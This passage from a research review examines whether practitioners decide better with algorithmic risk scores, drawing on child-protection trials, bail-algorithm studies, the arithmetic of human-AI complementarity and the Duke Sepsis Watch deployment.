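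Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalyzed the data in a longer 2022 paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, this time adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Because of the fault, 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the mark did not. Workers still investigated these at about the same rate as the referrals that did carry it, which is less surprising because most still had fairly high scores on the screen.

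The researchers could partly predict the size of an error from the details of the case, so families with understated scores may have looked more worrying for other reasons. The data are good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they recognised it as wrong. Someone who listened to the caller, read the file and treated the score as one consideration among several would have made the same decisions without suspecting a fault.

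Mistaken marks may still have influenced workers. They investigated mistakenly marked referrals more often than similar unmarked ones, and those investigations led to services less often. There were only 41 of these referrals, and neither difference met the strict test of significance that Fogliato and colleagues used. These results are compatible with the earlier comparison, since workers may have resisted mistaken marks more than correct ones and still followed some they should have ignored. Having to ask a supervisor for approval would have made resistance harder.

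### What the call workers had

The workers had information that did not depend on the score. They knew what the caller had said, and they could still find the correct history in the county's own records. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. By contrast, Schlicker's participants had a recording, a picture of it, the patient's age group and sex, and the place on the chest where the recording was made. They had little else to consult if they were unsure about the sound.

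De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers' earlier experience and access to the records probably contributed, but they could not test either separately. Workers who started after the tool arrived might respond differently because they may have had less practice interpreting the raw records.

The source of the information may also explain why people miss different kinds of error in different settings. A caller who describes an injured child gives a worker a reason to act even when the score is low, but nothing comparable draws a radiologist's attention to a faint cancer that the software has not marked. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

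Workers often decided well despite the wrong scores, but the tool kept producing them. The researchers' data on these scores run until December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had shown the information behind each score. Workers might equally have trusted that display, stopped opening the original records, and lost the advantage that protected them.

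### What can an organisation monitor?

An organisation can pool cases from many practitioners, none of whom sees them all. If the doctor in the earlier example worked in a hospital that recorded 1,000 such comparisons, the fall in the model's accuracy would raise the number of disagreements from about 260 to about 440, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison works best if clinicians record their answers before they see the model's. Otherwise they will adopt some of its mistakes, and the number of disagreements will understate the decline. Answering first could therefore help the hospital even if it didn't make the clinician more accurate. Because it takes time, a hospital might require it for only a sample of cases.

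Organisations can also check what goes into a model. In Allegheny County, regularly recalculating a few hundred scores from the original records would have shown that most of the marks were missing. Counting marks each month might not have been enough, because if the fault was present from the start, the count would not have dropped suddenly.

Other failures become visible only across many patients. A sepsis model might give a large group of patients a 20 percent risk when 40 percent of them develop sepsis. A doctor who treats three of them can't tell this from their outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model already in use that had an area under the curve of only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently (0.5 is no better than guessing). Nobody had noticed during routine use that its risk estimates had become less accurate.

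Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to find such problems, because they can track changes in how common a condition is and compare results between groups of patients. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, cites recent studies that cast doubt on whether a reader and an AI tool will reliably catch each other's errors.

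Monitoring also has limits. More disagreements between practitioners and the model could mean that the model has deteriorated or that new staff judge cases differently, and experts would have to review a sample of cases to find out. They may also have to wait for reliable outcomes. A cancer missed at screening can take two years to be discovered, and if nobody investigates a report about a child, the agency may never learn whether the child was in danger.

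## Are decisions better when practitioners decide with AI support?

To improve on a model, a practitioner has to catch its errors and also accept its advice when it is right and she is wrong. How much AI support improves decisions depends on what they are compared with. A hospital considering new software for its doctors needs to know whether they do better with it than without it, while someone who wonders whether the doctor is needed should compare doctor and software together with the software alone.

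In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) warn that a tool that predicts well may not outperform judges, and that one that does outperform them may still not improve their decisions, for example because they routinely disregard it. Complementarity is a demanding standard because the practitioner and model together must outperform each of them alone.

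### The arithmetic of complementarity

Some tasks have two possible answers, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture. If a practitioner and a model judge the same X-rays separately, every case falls into one of four groups. The shares below are invented.

| | Practitioner right | Practitioner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | c = 74% | a = 16% |
| Model wrong | b = 6% | 4% |

The model is right in 90 percent of cases (74 + 16) and the practitioner in 80 percent (74 + 6). Suppose she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. She will then be right in the first 74 percent and wrong in the last 4 percent. The other 22 percent are disagreements, and her final accuracy depends on how she settles them:

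joint accuracy = c + a × p + b × q

Here p is the chance that she accepts the model's advice when it is correct, and q is the chance that she rejects it when it is wrong. If both are 0.7, the pair reaches 89.4 percent:

0.74 + 0.16 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.894

The practitioner gained more than nine percentage points by using the model, but the model alone would have done slightly better. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, the practitioner and the model together reach 92.2 percent, which is higher than either reaches alone.

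The practitioner does better than the model only if she corrects it more often than she wrongly overrules it, that is, if b × q is larger than a × (1 − p). In the first example, she corrects the model in 4.2 percent of cases and wrongly overrules it in 4.8 percent. In the second, the figures are 5.4 and 3.2 percent.

To be more accurate than the model, she has to recognise which of them is right when they disagree. If she accepted its advice in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of the case, her accuracy would lie between her own 80 percent and the model's 90 percent, however large that share was.

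A practitioner with AI support will find it harder to outperform the model as the model improves. Suppose the model is right in 97 percent of cases and the practitioner alone is right in 80 percent. In 2 percent of all cases, she is right and the model is wrong. Even if she kept all of those correct answers, she would have to accept about 90 percent of the model's correct advice when her own answer was wrong just to match the model's accuracy.

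Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions of this kind and apply them to seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger algorithm less often. A better model can therefore reduce q as well as b. They find that complementarity is still possible with some automation bias, as long as people and the model tend to make different mistakes.

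The formula for complementarity leaves out several things that matter in practice. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so it can't help a doctor who disagrees with the AI about a current case. It also measures the pair only against its own members. A pair that is right 60 percent of the time achieves complementarity if neither member alone exceeds 55 percent, even though the pair is still wrong 40 percent of the time. An average gain can hide a loss for one group of people, and a small gain may take more of the practitioner's time than it is worth.

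### The Colorado trial

Child protection workers rarely learn what the right answer was, so researchers can seldom score their decisions against it, as they can in other experiments. Grimon and Mills instead tracked what happened to the children. Their trial in Colorado took in 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomised whole households, and a family that was reported again stayed in its original group. They then looked for the children in statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the model's developers had used.

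Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, slightly more often than the conventional limit of 5. The main outcome, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher among children the agency placed in foster care during the trial than among the rest.

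These figures come from the February 2026 version of the study. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills estimated the fall in child injuries at 29 percent.

For 11 percent of the children in the score group, the tool was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to open it. Those children did about as well as the children in the group without scores. This makes the result more credible, because it is the pattern one would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score.

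### How did the score help?

Teams investigated the same share of families with and without the tool, and high-scoring families were no more likely to get a visit when the team could see the score. The simplest explanation, that teams sent more investigators to high-scoring families, is therefore wrong.

Instead, the teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Children whom they decided not to investigate later came to less harm if the team had seen a score, though this difference was significant only at a looser threshold of 10 percent. The agency did not investigate these families after that decision, so the difference seems to come from which children the teams chose not to investigate. Investigators, who did not normally know the scores, also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the other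 group.

When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes, and more often used words such as "prior" and "new". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on whether the latest report meant something had changed. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or talked for at least 15 minutes. Word counts from uneven notes are weak evidence about how people think, but they are consistent with the other results.

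Practitioners also have good reasons not to follow a high score automatically. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. The model estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care, but the team had to decide whether an investigation would help.

The score may have made investigations fairer too. Without it, Black children with below-median scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with such scores, but the rates were similar when it was available. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain. The tool may also have narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children, but those estimates are compatible with no change. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant effect,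 but Grimon and Mills traced that result to an error in how their statistical software combined the tests.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decision, because state law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead used the children whose teams saw no score to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. They ranked these children by risk and assumed that the algorithm would have chosen the 30 percent at highest risk for investigation, the same share as the teams chose. They then estimated each child's outcome under those choices.

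| Team's actual decision | Algorithm's supposed decision | Outcome used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The observed one |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | The observed one |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | The observed one, as if losing the visit did no harm |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | Better than the observed one, by an amount the researchers varied |

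In the third row, the algorithm has an advantage because it can cancel a useful visit without penalty. Even so, the teams with the score did slightly better than this best-case algorithm across the benefits of an investigation that the researchers consider realistic. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the algorithm would outperform automation. The comparison makes this plausible, since the teams did at least as well as the algorithm alone even though the comparison favored the algorithm, but it doesn't establish their conclusion. It also applies only to this algorithm, which had no access to the new allegation. A model that could read the hotline worker's account might do better alone, and might also leave the team with less to add.

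A second comparison tests whether the county should have required investigations for the highest scores, much as Allegheny County made them the default. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not have the score, and only 0.1 above when it did. A mandatory rule could have protected some children before the tool was introduced. Once workers had the score, they were already finding most of the children whom such a rule would have caught, so mandatory investigations would have brought little further benefit for the resources they required.

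If the agency had chosen families by score alone, it would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm to those children more than teams that had the score did.

Some features of the arrangement may be hard to reproduce. Workers decided in groups, understood which data the model could and couldn't use, and had information it lacked. The tool's lead developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, also leads the research programme that includes the trial. The researchers registered the study and its hospital outcomes in advance, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the results, but they chose the combined index later.

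### A different mechanism in Northampton County

Baron and colleagues tested a risk score at another point in the child protection process. They randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received the usual records for every referral, and for some they also received the score.

| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
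| Who used the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response at the highest predicted risk | No increase in investigations | More foster-care placements and services |
| Main sign of benefit | Fewer injury admissions and a lower index of harm | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

In Northampton County, the agency did more for the children whom the model rated most at risk, and little changed for the others. People usually imagine a risk score working this way, with the model identifying cases that practitioners might have underestimated and the practitioners acting on them. In terms of the formula, practitioners accept more of the model's correct advice.

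The formula describes Colorado less well because it treats the practitioner's own accuracy as fixed, whereas the score there seems to have improved workers' judgement about matters it did not measure. An agency that evaluated the tool by counting how often workers followed high scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Some measures of benefit are also weaker than others. A fall in later reports could mean that children were safer, but reports depend on who sees a child and decides to call. Some of the fall might reflect more children living in foster care, away from the home that prompted the first report. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in later reports in Colorado, even though outcomes measured from hospital records improved, and they consider such reports a noisy measure. Hospital records from Northampton County would help to settle whether children there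 were safer.

Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined the same concern by studying the introduction of Allegheny County's tool, without a randomised trial. Grimon and Mills describe an earlier version of that paper as showing smaller racial disparities but less clear effects on children's welfare.

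Both randomised trials are good evidence that practitioners can do better with a score than without one. They are much weaker evidence that practitioners with a score do better than the model alone, because neither trial had a group in which the model made the decisions.

### Judges who override the algorithm

Research on bail has produced less encouraging results. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no more accurate than random ones. The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

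The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, but the explanation fits a distinction that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw between informative details and merely vivid ones. A judge in the courtroom notices details that aren't in any database, and these improve a decision only if the judge can tell which are informative. An expression of remorse, for example, may help to predict what a defendant will do, while the defendant's demeanour may be vivid but uninformative.

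### The Dane County experiment

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared a judge's decisions with and without recommendations. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. This tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying a deposit.

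The 1,891 cases come from interim data covering about 40 percent of those enrolled in the experiment. The recommendations changed some decisions. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in about 30 percent of cases when the judge could not see them and in about 25 percent when the judge could. But neither the judge's overall error rate nor the rate of either kind of mistake changed significantly.

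Those mistakes are hard to measure because nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment offers a way around this problem. Take an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group. Without recommendations, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 defendants, of whom 600 appear in court and 150 don't. With recommendations, the judge gives them to 740, of whom 595 appear and 145 don't, so there are five fewer mistaken releases. Because cases were assigned by chance, each group should contain about the same number of people who would appear if released. Five fewer of them were released in the second group, so about five more must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The total number of mistakes is therefore about the same, even though we can't identify which defendants received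 cash bail unnecessarily. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same reasoning.

Ben-Michael and colleagues could not compare the judge with the PSA as directly, because the PSA never decided a case alone. When it recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail, the outcome under a signature bond was again missing. They therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had, given the data they observed. Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge's decisions did. They found no significant reduction in mistakes of the other kind.

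Whether this makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new violent crime, the results favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a mistaken release. For missing court, an unnecessary cash bail would have to count at least 1.63 times as much. Below those values the comparison is inconclusive, and the results did not favour the PSA at any weighting the researchers tried.

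They also tried replacing the judge with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the same recorded facts as the PSA and told it to weigh the risks of release against unnecessary jail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The model is old by late 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how current ones would perform. A newer model with the same inputs would still have no information about what happened in the courtroom.

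### Can both bail results be right?

Angelova and colleagues suggest that most judges should defer to the algorithm more. The Dane County study, which measures something different, suggests that replacing the judge with the algorithm would make decisions worse.

| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | How accurate judges are when they override an algorithm | Whether seeing recommendations makes decisions more accurate |
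| Main comparison | Each judge's overrides with the algorithm's decisions | Decisions with recommendations and decisions without them |
| Result | 90 percent of judges do worse than the algorithm | No significant change |

A recommendation can fail to improve decisions even when the judge's overrides are poor. The judge may reject good and bad advice alike, or may already know most of the information in it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined overrides and found no sign that seeing the recommendations made the judge better at choosing which ones to reject.

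The results also depend on which judges take part. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the Dane County experiment evaluated only one judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues use a slightly updated version of the same data. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, the experiment may have involved one of them, and it can't show what would happen with the other nine.

The cutoff for recommending cash bail probably matters just as much. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of the Dane County cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. Only 18 percent of cases ended in a missed court date and 5 percent in a new violent crime. A tool that ranks defendants fairly well will still recommend cash bail unnecessarily in many cases if officials set the cutoff that low. Like Kentucky's recommendation, the cutoff was a policy choice, and a more lenient one might have made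 the PSA look better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for deciding when to show the judge a recommendation. For new crimes of any kind, the rule showed it only for defendants with high scores on several measures, and would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude from the wider research that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

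### What earlier experiments found

The best-known summary of the older evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was stronger alone, the people or the AI.

This finding is now partly out of date, because newer models have overtaken the systems used in the experiments. A better model should correct more of the practitioner's mistakes and make fewer for her to correct, so the two together should outperform the practitioner alone more easily, but the model alone less easily. In the trial of doctors using GPT-4, for example, doctors scored higher with the model than without it, but no higher than the model alone.

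One exception is the sepsis experiment, where physicians who saw a recommendation did much better than they would have by following it, although the gain over no advice was not statistically significant. This fits a suggestion Grimon and Mills take from the meta-analysis, that combining people and models works better where the people have more expertise than the model and know where their advantage lies.

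*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) returns to the same experiments and emphasises feedback. People who learn the correct answer after each case can find out how reliable they and the AI are, and how best to combine their judgement with the AI's. Experiments that never reveal the answers give participants little chance to do this, but many practitioners are in the same position because they learn the outcome late or never.

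### Two independent judgements and a tiebreaker

If people struggle to recognise good advice, another option is not to ask them to. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure with three steps:

1. A practitioner and a model judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second practitioner decides, also without having seen the model's answer.

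Every final answer has at least one person behind it, and nobody has to decide how far to trust the model.

Berger and colleagues compared this independent procedure with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, four of them medical, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

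Their data also provide rare measurements of p and q. Across the datasets, the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. People disagreed with it in about a third of cases. In 21 percent of all cases the AI was right and the person was wrong, and in 13 percent the person was right and the AI was wrong. Putting these averages into the formula gives a rough idea of why the independent procedure did better.

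| Who settles the disagreement | Accepts the AI's answer when it is right (p) | Rejects it when it is wrong (q) | Approximate overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 74% |
| A second person who hasn't seen it | 71% | 47% | 77% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and, when the AI was correct, agreed with it far more often than they did. This person also repeated more of the AI's mistakes, probably because cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. The gain outweighed the added mistakes because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

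The accuracy of about 77 percent is no higher than the AI's own. In datasets where people with ordinary advice did worse than the AI alone, the independent procedure narrowed the gap, and where they did better, it increased their advantage. The procedure therefore uses people's judgement better than ordinary advice does, but it doesn't guarantee that people and the AI together will do better than either alone.

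The procedure may also be the wrong choice where practitioners are involved mainly to catch the model's errors. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who had received the AI's advice. An agency that fears a rare but disastrous mistake by the model might prefer to have people decide with the AI's advice, even though that is less accurate overall.

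The other drawback is the extra staff time, since between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person. In breast cancer screening, two radiologists already read most scans, so this approach could still save work, as MASAI's use of risk scores did. A clinic with one doctor on duty would struggle to arrange a second opinion on a third of its patients.

The procedure did worse than simply giving the first person advice when the second person, who acts as tiebreaker, was a weak performer, and considerably better when the tiebreaker was a strong one. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the role for senior staff. The procedure also did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, people were right only 51 percent of the time on that task, so a tiebreaker was close to guessing and could add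 little.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure in these comparisons by pairing answers that people had already given separately. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, which might encourage more careful work, and would probably guess that one of the two earlier answers came from the model. A hospital would have to test whether the advantage holds in practice.

### How do tests differ from real work?

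In most of these experiments, a person looks at a case, sees the AI's answer, and accepts or rejects it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that this design leaves out much of what determines whether a tool helps clinicians.

Practitioners often accept only part of an AI's output, as physicians did in the sepsis experiment. A doctor may also look again at a test result because the AI's answer surprised her. An experiment that records only agreement or disagreement does not capture either response, and the formula does not account for them.

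Another difference is that in a study, the AI's answer usually appears just as the participant is ready to use it, while on a ward it may arrive after the doctor has ordered the treatment, too late to be useful. Study participants also tend to look at the output because that is their task. The Colorado results include every child whose team could have opened the tool, whether or not it did, so they are closer to what another agency could expect.

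The outcome also usually depends on what happens after the decision. If a wrong AI diagnosis misleads a doctor, researchers may count that as a failure, but the same diagnosis might lead her to order a test or an early follow-up that reveals the real problem. Conversely, a correct prediction doesn't help a patient if the hospital has no bed or the doctor has no treatment to offer.

Experiments can also remove the practitioner's main advantage, which is information the model lacks. When researchers give the person and the model the same image or list of facts, the person has few ways to be right where the model is wrong, so b is small. Laboratory results may therefore understate what practitioners add. They may also overstate it, because participants usually have time to think and no other patients waiting.

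Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic work. In radiology, for example, a study could ask doctors to write their findings in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of asking whether they accept the AI's diagnosis. They also caution against assuming that results for an AI in one role apply to another. A model that improves decisions as a second opinion may not do so as a bedside alert, even if its predictions are the same.

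## How should roles be divided at the start of a project?

How much a model helps depends partly on its role. Teams decide much of that role before they train anything, sometimes without noticing that they are assigning work. The table shows five early choices and how they turned out for the child protection tool in Colorado.

| Early choice | Answer in Colorado | Effect on practitioners |
|---|---|---|
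| Which decision to support | Whether to investigate a report | Investigators, who visit later, normally work without the score |
| Which outcome to predict | Placement in foster care within two years | The team has to judge immediate danger itself |
| Who receives the output | The whole team, after hearing the allegation | Members discuss the score together |
| Who may ignore it | Everyone | Nobody has to open the tool |
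| What happens after disagreement | The team's decision stands | A high score triggers nothing automatically |

Allegheny County answered the last two questions differently. It set a default for the highest-risk referrals and required approval to override it, so its staff had a different role from the Colorado teams.

### Choosing what the model predicts

Practitioners often care about something that no database records directly, such as whether a child is in danger. Developers then need a measurable substitute, called a proxy. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) retell a car finance case in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*. A team wanted to match borrowers with dealers by predicting whether a dealer would approve a loan. It didn't have all the dealers' decisions, so it predicted credit scores instead.

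Suppose a dealer would accept a buyer with a poor credit score because she has a steady job. A model based only on credit scores can't take her job into account. If the company sends buyers only to the dealers the model selects, this dealer never gets to consider her. The developers have moved a judgement from the dealer to the model because credit scores were easier to get than other data.

The developers in Allegheny County also predicted proxies, namely foster care placement and new referrals about children the agency had not investigated. In research described by Guo and colleagues, workers objected that these outcomes reflected severe, long-term maltreatment, whereas their priority was immediate danger. Workers must weigh both in every case, but once the county attached a default to the score, the choice of outcomes partly determined that weighing in advance. The Colorado model's proxy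 mattered less because its score did not trigger any action.

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment on how people choose a proxy. They asked 20 people at a university, all with some training in machine learning, to define what it means for COVID-19 to have harmed a student's academic performance or social and emotional life. Participants built each definition from answers to a student survey, choosing among 52 questions. A student counted as harmed if at least t of the chosen answers passed their cut-offs. With t = 1, for example, a definition might include any student who agreed that her performance had worsened since classroom teaching stopped, or who worried about her mental health all the time. Software then trained a model to predict the resulting label from other survey answers.

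Each participant worked in two ways. In one, they picked the questions they considered relevant and then saw how well a model could predict the result. In the other, the software suggested changes to the definition and ranked them by how well a model could predict each one.

| | Participant chose first | Software ranked options first |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.737 | 0.773 |
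| Share of relevant themes the definition covered | 57% | 45% |
| Ease of reaching a satisfactory definition (out of 7) | 4.2 | 5.3 |

All three differences were statistically significant. With the ranking, participants built models that were better at predicting a narrower outcome, and they found the task easier. They also favored high-performing options when they chose first, but the ranking showed them more of those options.

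The experiment differs from a real project because each participant played both the developer and the expert, and spent at most 15 minutes on a task. In a hospital, a doctor might refuse a definition of the outcome that left out something important, even if the model predicted that outcome well. Guo and colleagues suggest that experts on a team could contribute what they know without seeing performance figures. Practitioners could do this simply by writing down what the outcome has to cover before developers show them any results.

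### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina involved its staff in most of these choices when it built Sepsis Watch, a tool for its emergency department. Members of the project team describe the work in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). Front-line clinicians proposed the project in October 2015, and the tool went live on 5 November 2018.

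The clinicians redefined the problem before anyone built a model. The project initially aimed to detect sepsis earlier, but they thought most treatment failures happened because staff didn't follow up, rather than because they missed the diagnosis. A federal quality measure calls for dozens of steps in the six hours after detection. Before the software launched, only 51 percent of patients who developed sepsis in the department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. The team therefore designed most of the software to track treatment after a physician had confirmed sepsis, whereas a team that started from the model might have built only an alarm.

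Duke also needed a proxy, because medicine has no single agreed definition of sepsis and experts who review the same cases often disagree. The choice of proxy can have a large effect. Guo and colleagues cite a comparison of four ways to set up sepsis prediction, in which the ratio of sepsis cases to other cases ranged from 1:15 to 1:750. At Duke, a group of clinicians chose criteria in line with the federal measure, and the model estimated whether a patient would meet them within four hours. The treating physician could still reach a different conclusion.

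The choice of who would receive the alerts came from an earlier failure. A previous warning system had sent pop-ups to front-line clinicians, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 percent of them. For Sepsis Watch, clinicians proposed using the rapid response nurses, who care for patients throughout the hospital when their condition worsens. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* places these nurses in the cardiac intensive care unit, so they were watching emergency patients from another part of the hospital. The process worked as follows:

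1. The software updated each patient's risk every hour, and checked every five minutes whether the patient already met the sepsis criteria.
2. A nurse with a tablet saw a black card for each patient who met the criteria and a red card for each one at high risk.
3. The nurse phoned the emergency physician in charge of the patient about every black or red card.
4. The physician decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. After a "no", the nurse moved the patient to a list called "Screened". After a "yes", the patient went on the "Treatment" list.
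5. The nurse checked that emergency staff completed the treatment, and called again if something was missing.

Nurses could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment themselves. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk. At the threshold for a red card, about one in five predictions was correct, so physicians could expect many calls about patients who would not develop sepsis.

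Front-line staff took part throughout. Clinicians reviewed the data that went into the model and checked patients' records before the team settled the threshold. Two nurses reviewed successive versions of the screen. The team designed the work process and the model together, gathered requirements before writing code, and ran the system for three months without using it for care. After launch, a committee of nurses, physicians and managers approved changes. For example, the response nurse at first phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages to the bedside nurse. The committee had the response nurse call the bedside nurse directly, because messages needed to reach the person giving treatment.

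All this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who helped. A smaller hospital might struggle to find that time.

### The work nobody had planned

The nurse's assigned role was to look at a card and phone a physician. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch and found that the role took much more work than this. Nurses read the patient's chart first so that they could answer questions, grouped several patients into one call, avoided phoning just before a shift change, and asked whether the physician had time to talk. Some waited for more test results before calling about a high-risk patient, which gave the physician less advance warning.

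Physicians also asked nurses why the software had rated a patient as high risk. The nurses couldn't say, because the model gave no reasons. According to one nurse, some physicians worried at first that they could be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation*. They argue that the tool disrupted the usual relations between nurses and physicians, and that nurses had to repair those relations for the tool to work. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* gives examples such as using knowledge of the team's schedules and asking physicians how they were to judge their mood. Elish and Watkins say organisations often overlook and undervalue this work. A hospital that counted only the minutes nurses spent on the phone would have underestimated how many nurses it needed.

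The developers probably made the calls less useful to physicians by including clinicians' own actions, such as ordering a lactate test or giving antibiotics, among the model's inputs. This improved the model's performance, but a physician who orders such a test often already suspects an infection, so a call prompted partly by that order may add little. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call about an hour later, which is plausible given these inputs.

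The process also gave nurses few options if they thought a physician was wrong. "I don't try to argue with them," one nurse said, explaining that the physician could see the patient and she could see only a screen. Another said it would be hard to press for antibiotics with physicians who didn't know her. The rule that physicians decide was clear, but the steps the team describes included no way for nurses to ask for a second opinion.

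Nurses were more positive about the tool than physicians. The nurses had received thorough in-person training and regular data on results, while the physicians heard about the tool in meetings and emails and never used the screen. This fits the idea that involvement builds support, but nurses may also have been more positive because the tool gave them a role they enjoyed, while it interrupted physicians. Four of the 15 people interviewed had also helped to develop the tool.

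The team later used the interviews to change the rules so that nurses no longer had to call when a physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes another hospital system, where nurses had discretion from the start. They received the alerts, decided whether to involve a physician, and passed on about 55 percent. The study also found that patients whose alerts reached a physician were more likely to get antibiotics in time. Nurses may have passed on the clearest cases, though, so this doesn't show that passing on an alert sped up treatment.

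The two papers by Duke's team are good evidence about how a hospital can organise such a project and the work involved. They don't report whether patients did better, so they can't show that this division of roles improved care.

### Who decides, and who has to answer for it?

Dividing roles means settling who has authority over a decision and who is accountable for it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, define authority as issuing the decision and accountability as having to justify it, explain it or bear its consequences. They interviewed 16 people who use AI at work and found three arrangements.

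| Role of the AI | Example | Who has authority | What the worker has to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software marks possible abnormalities on a scan | The radiologist | The radiologist's own decision |
| Arbiter | Software approves or refuses a loan | The software | A refusal that the bank employee did not choose |
| Manager | Software assigns shifts or recommends whom to hire | In practice, largely the software | Any departure from its output |

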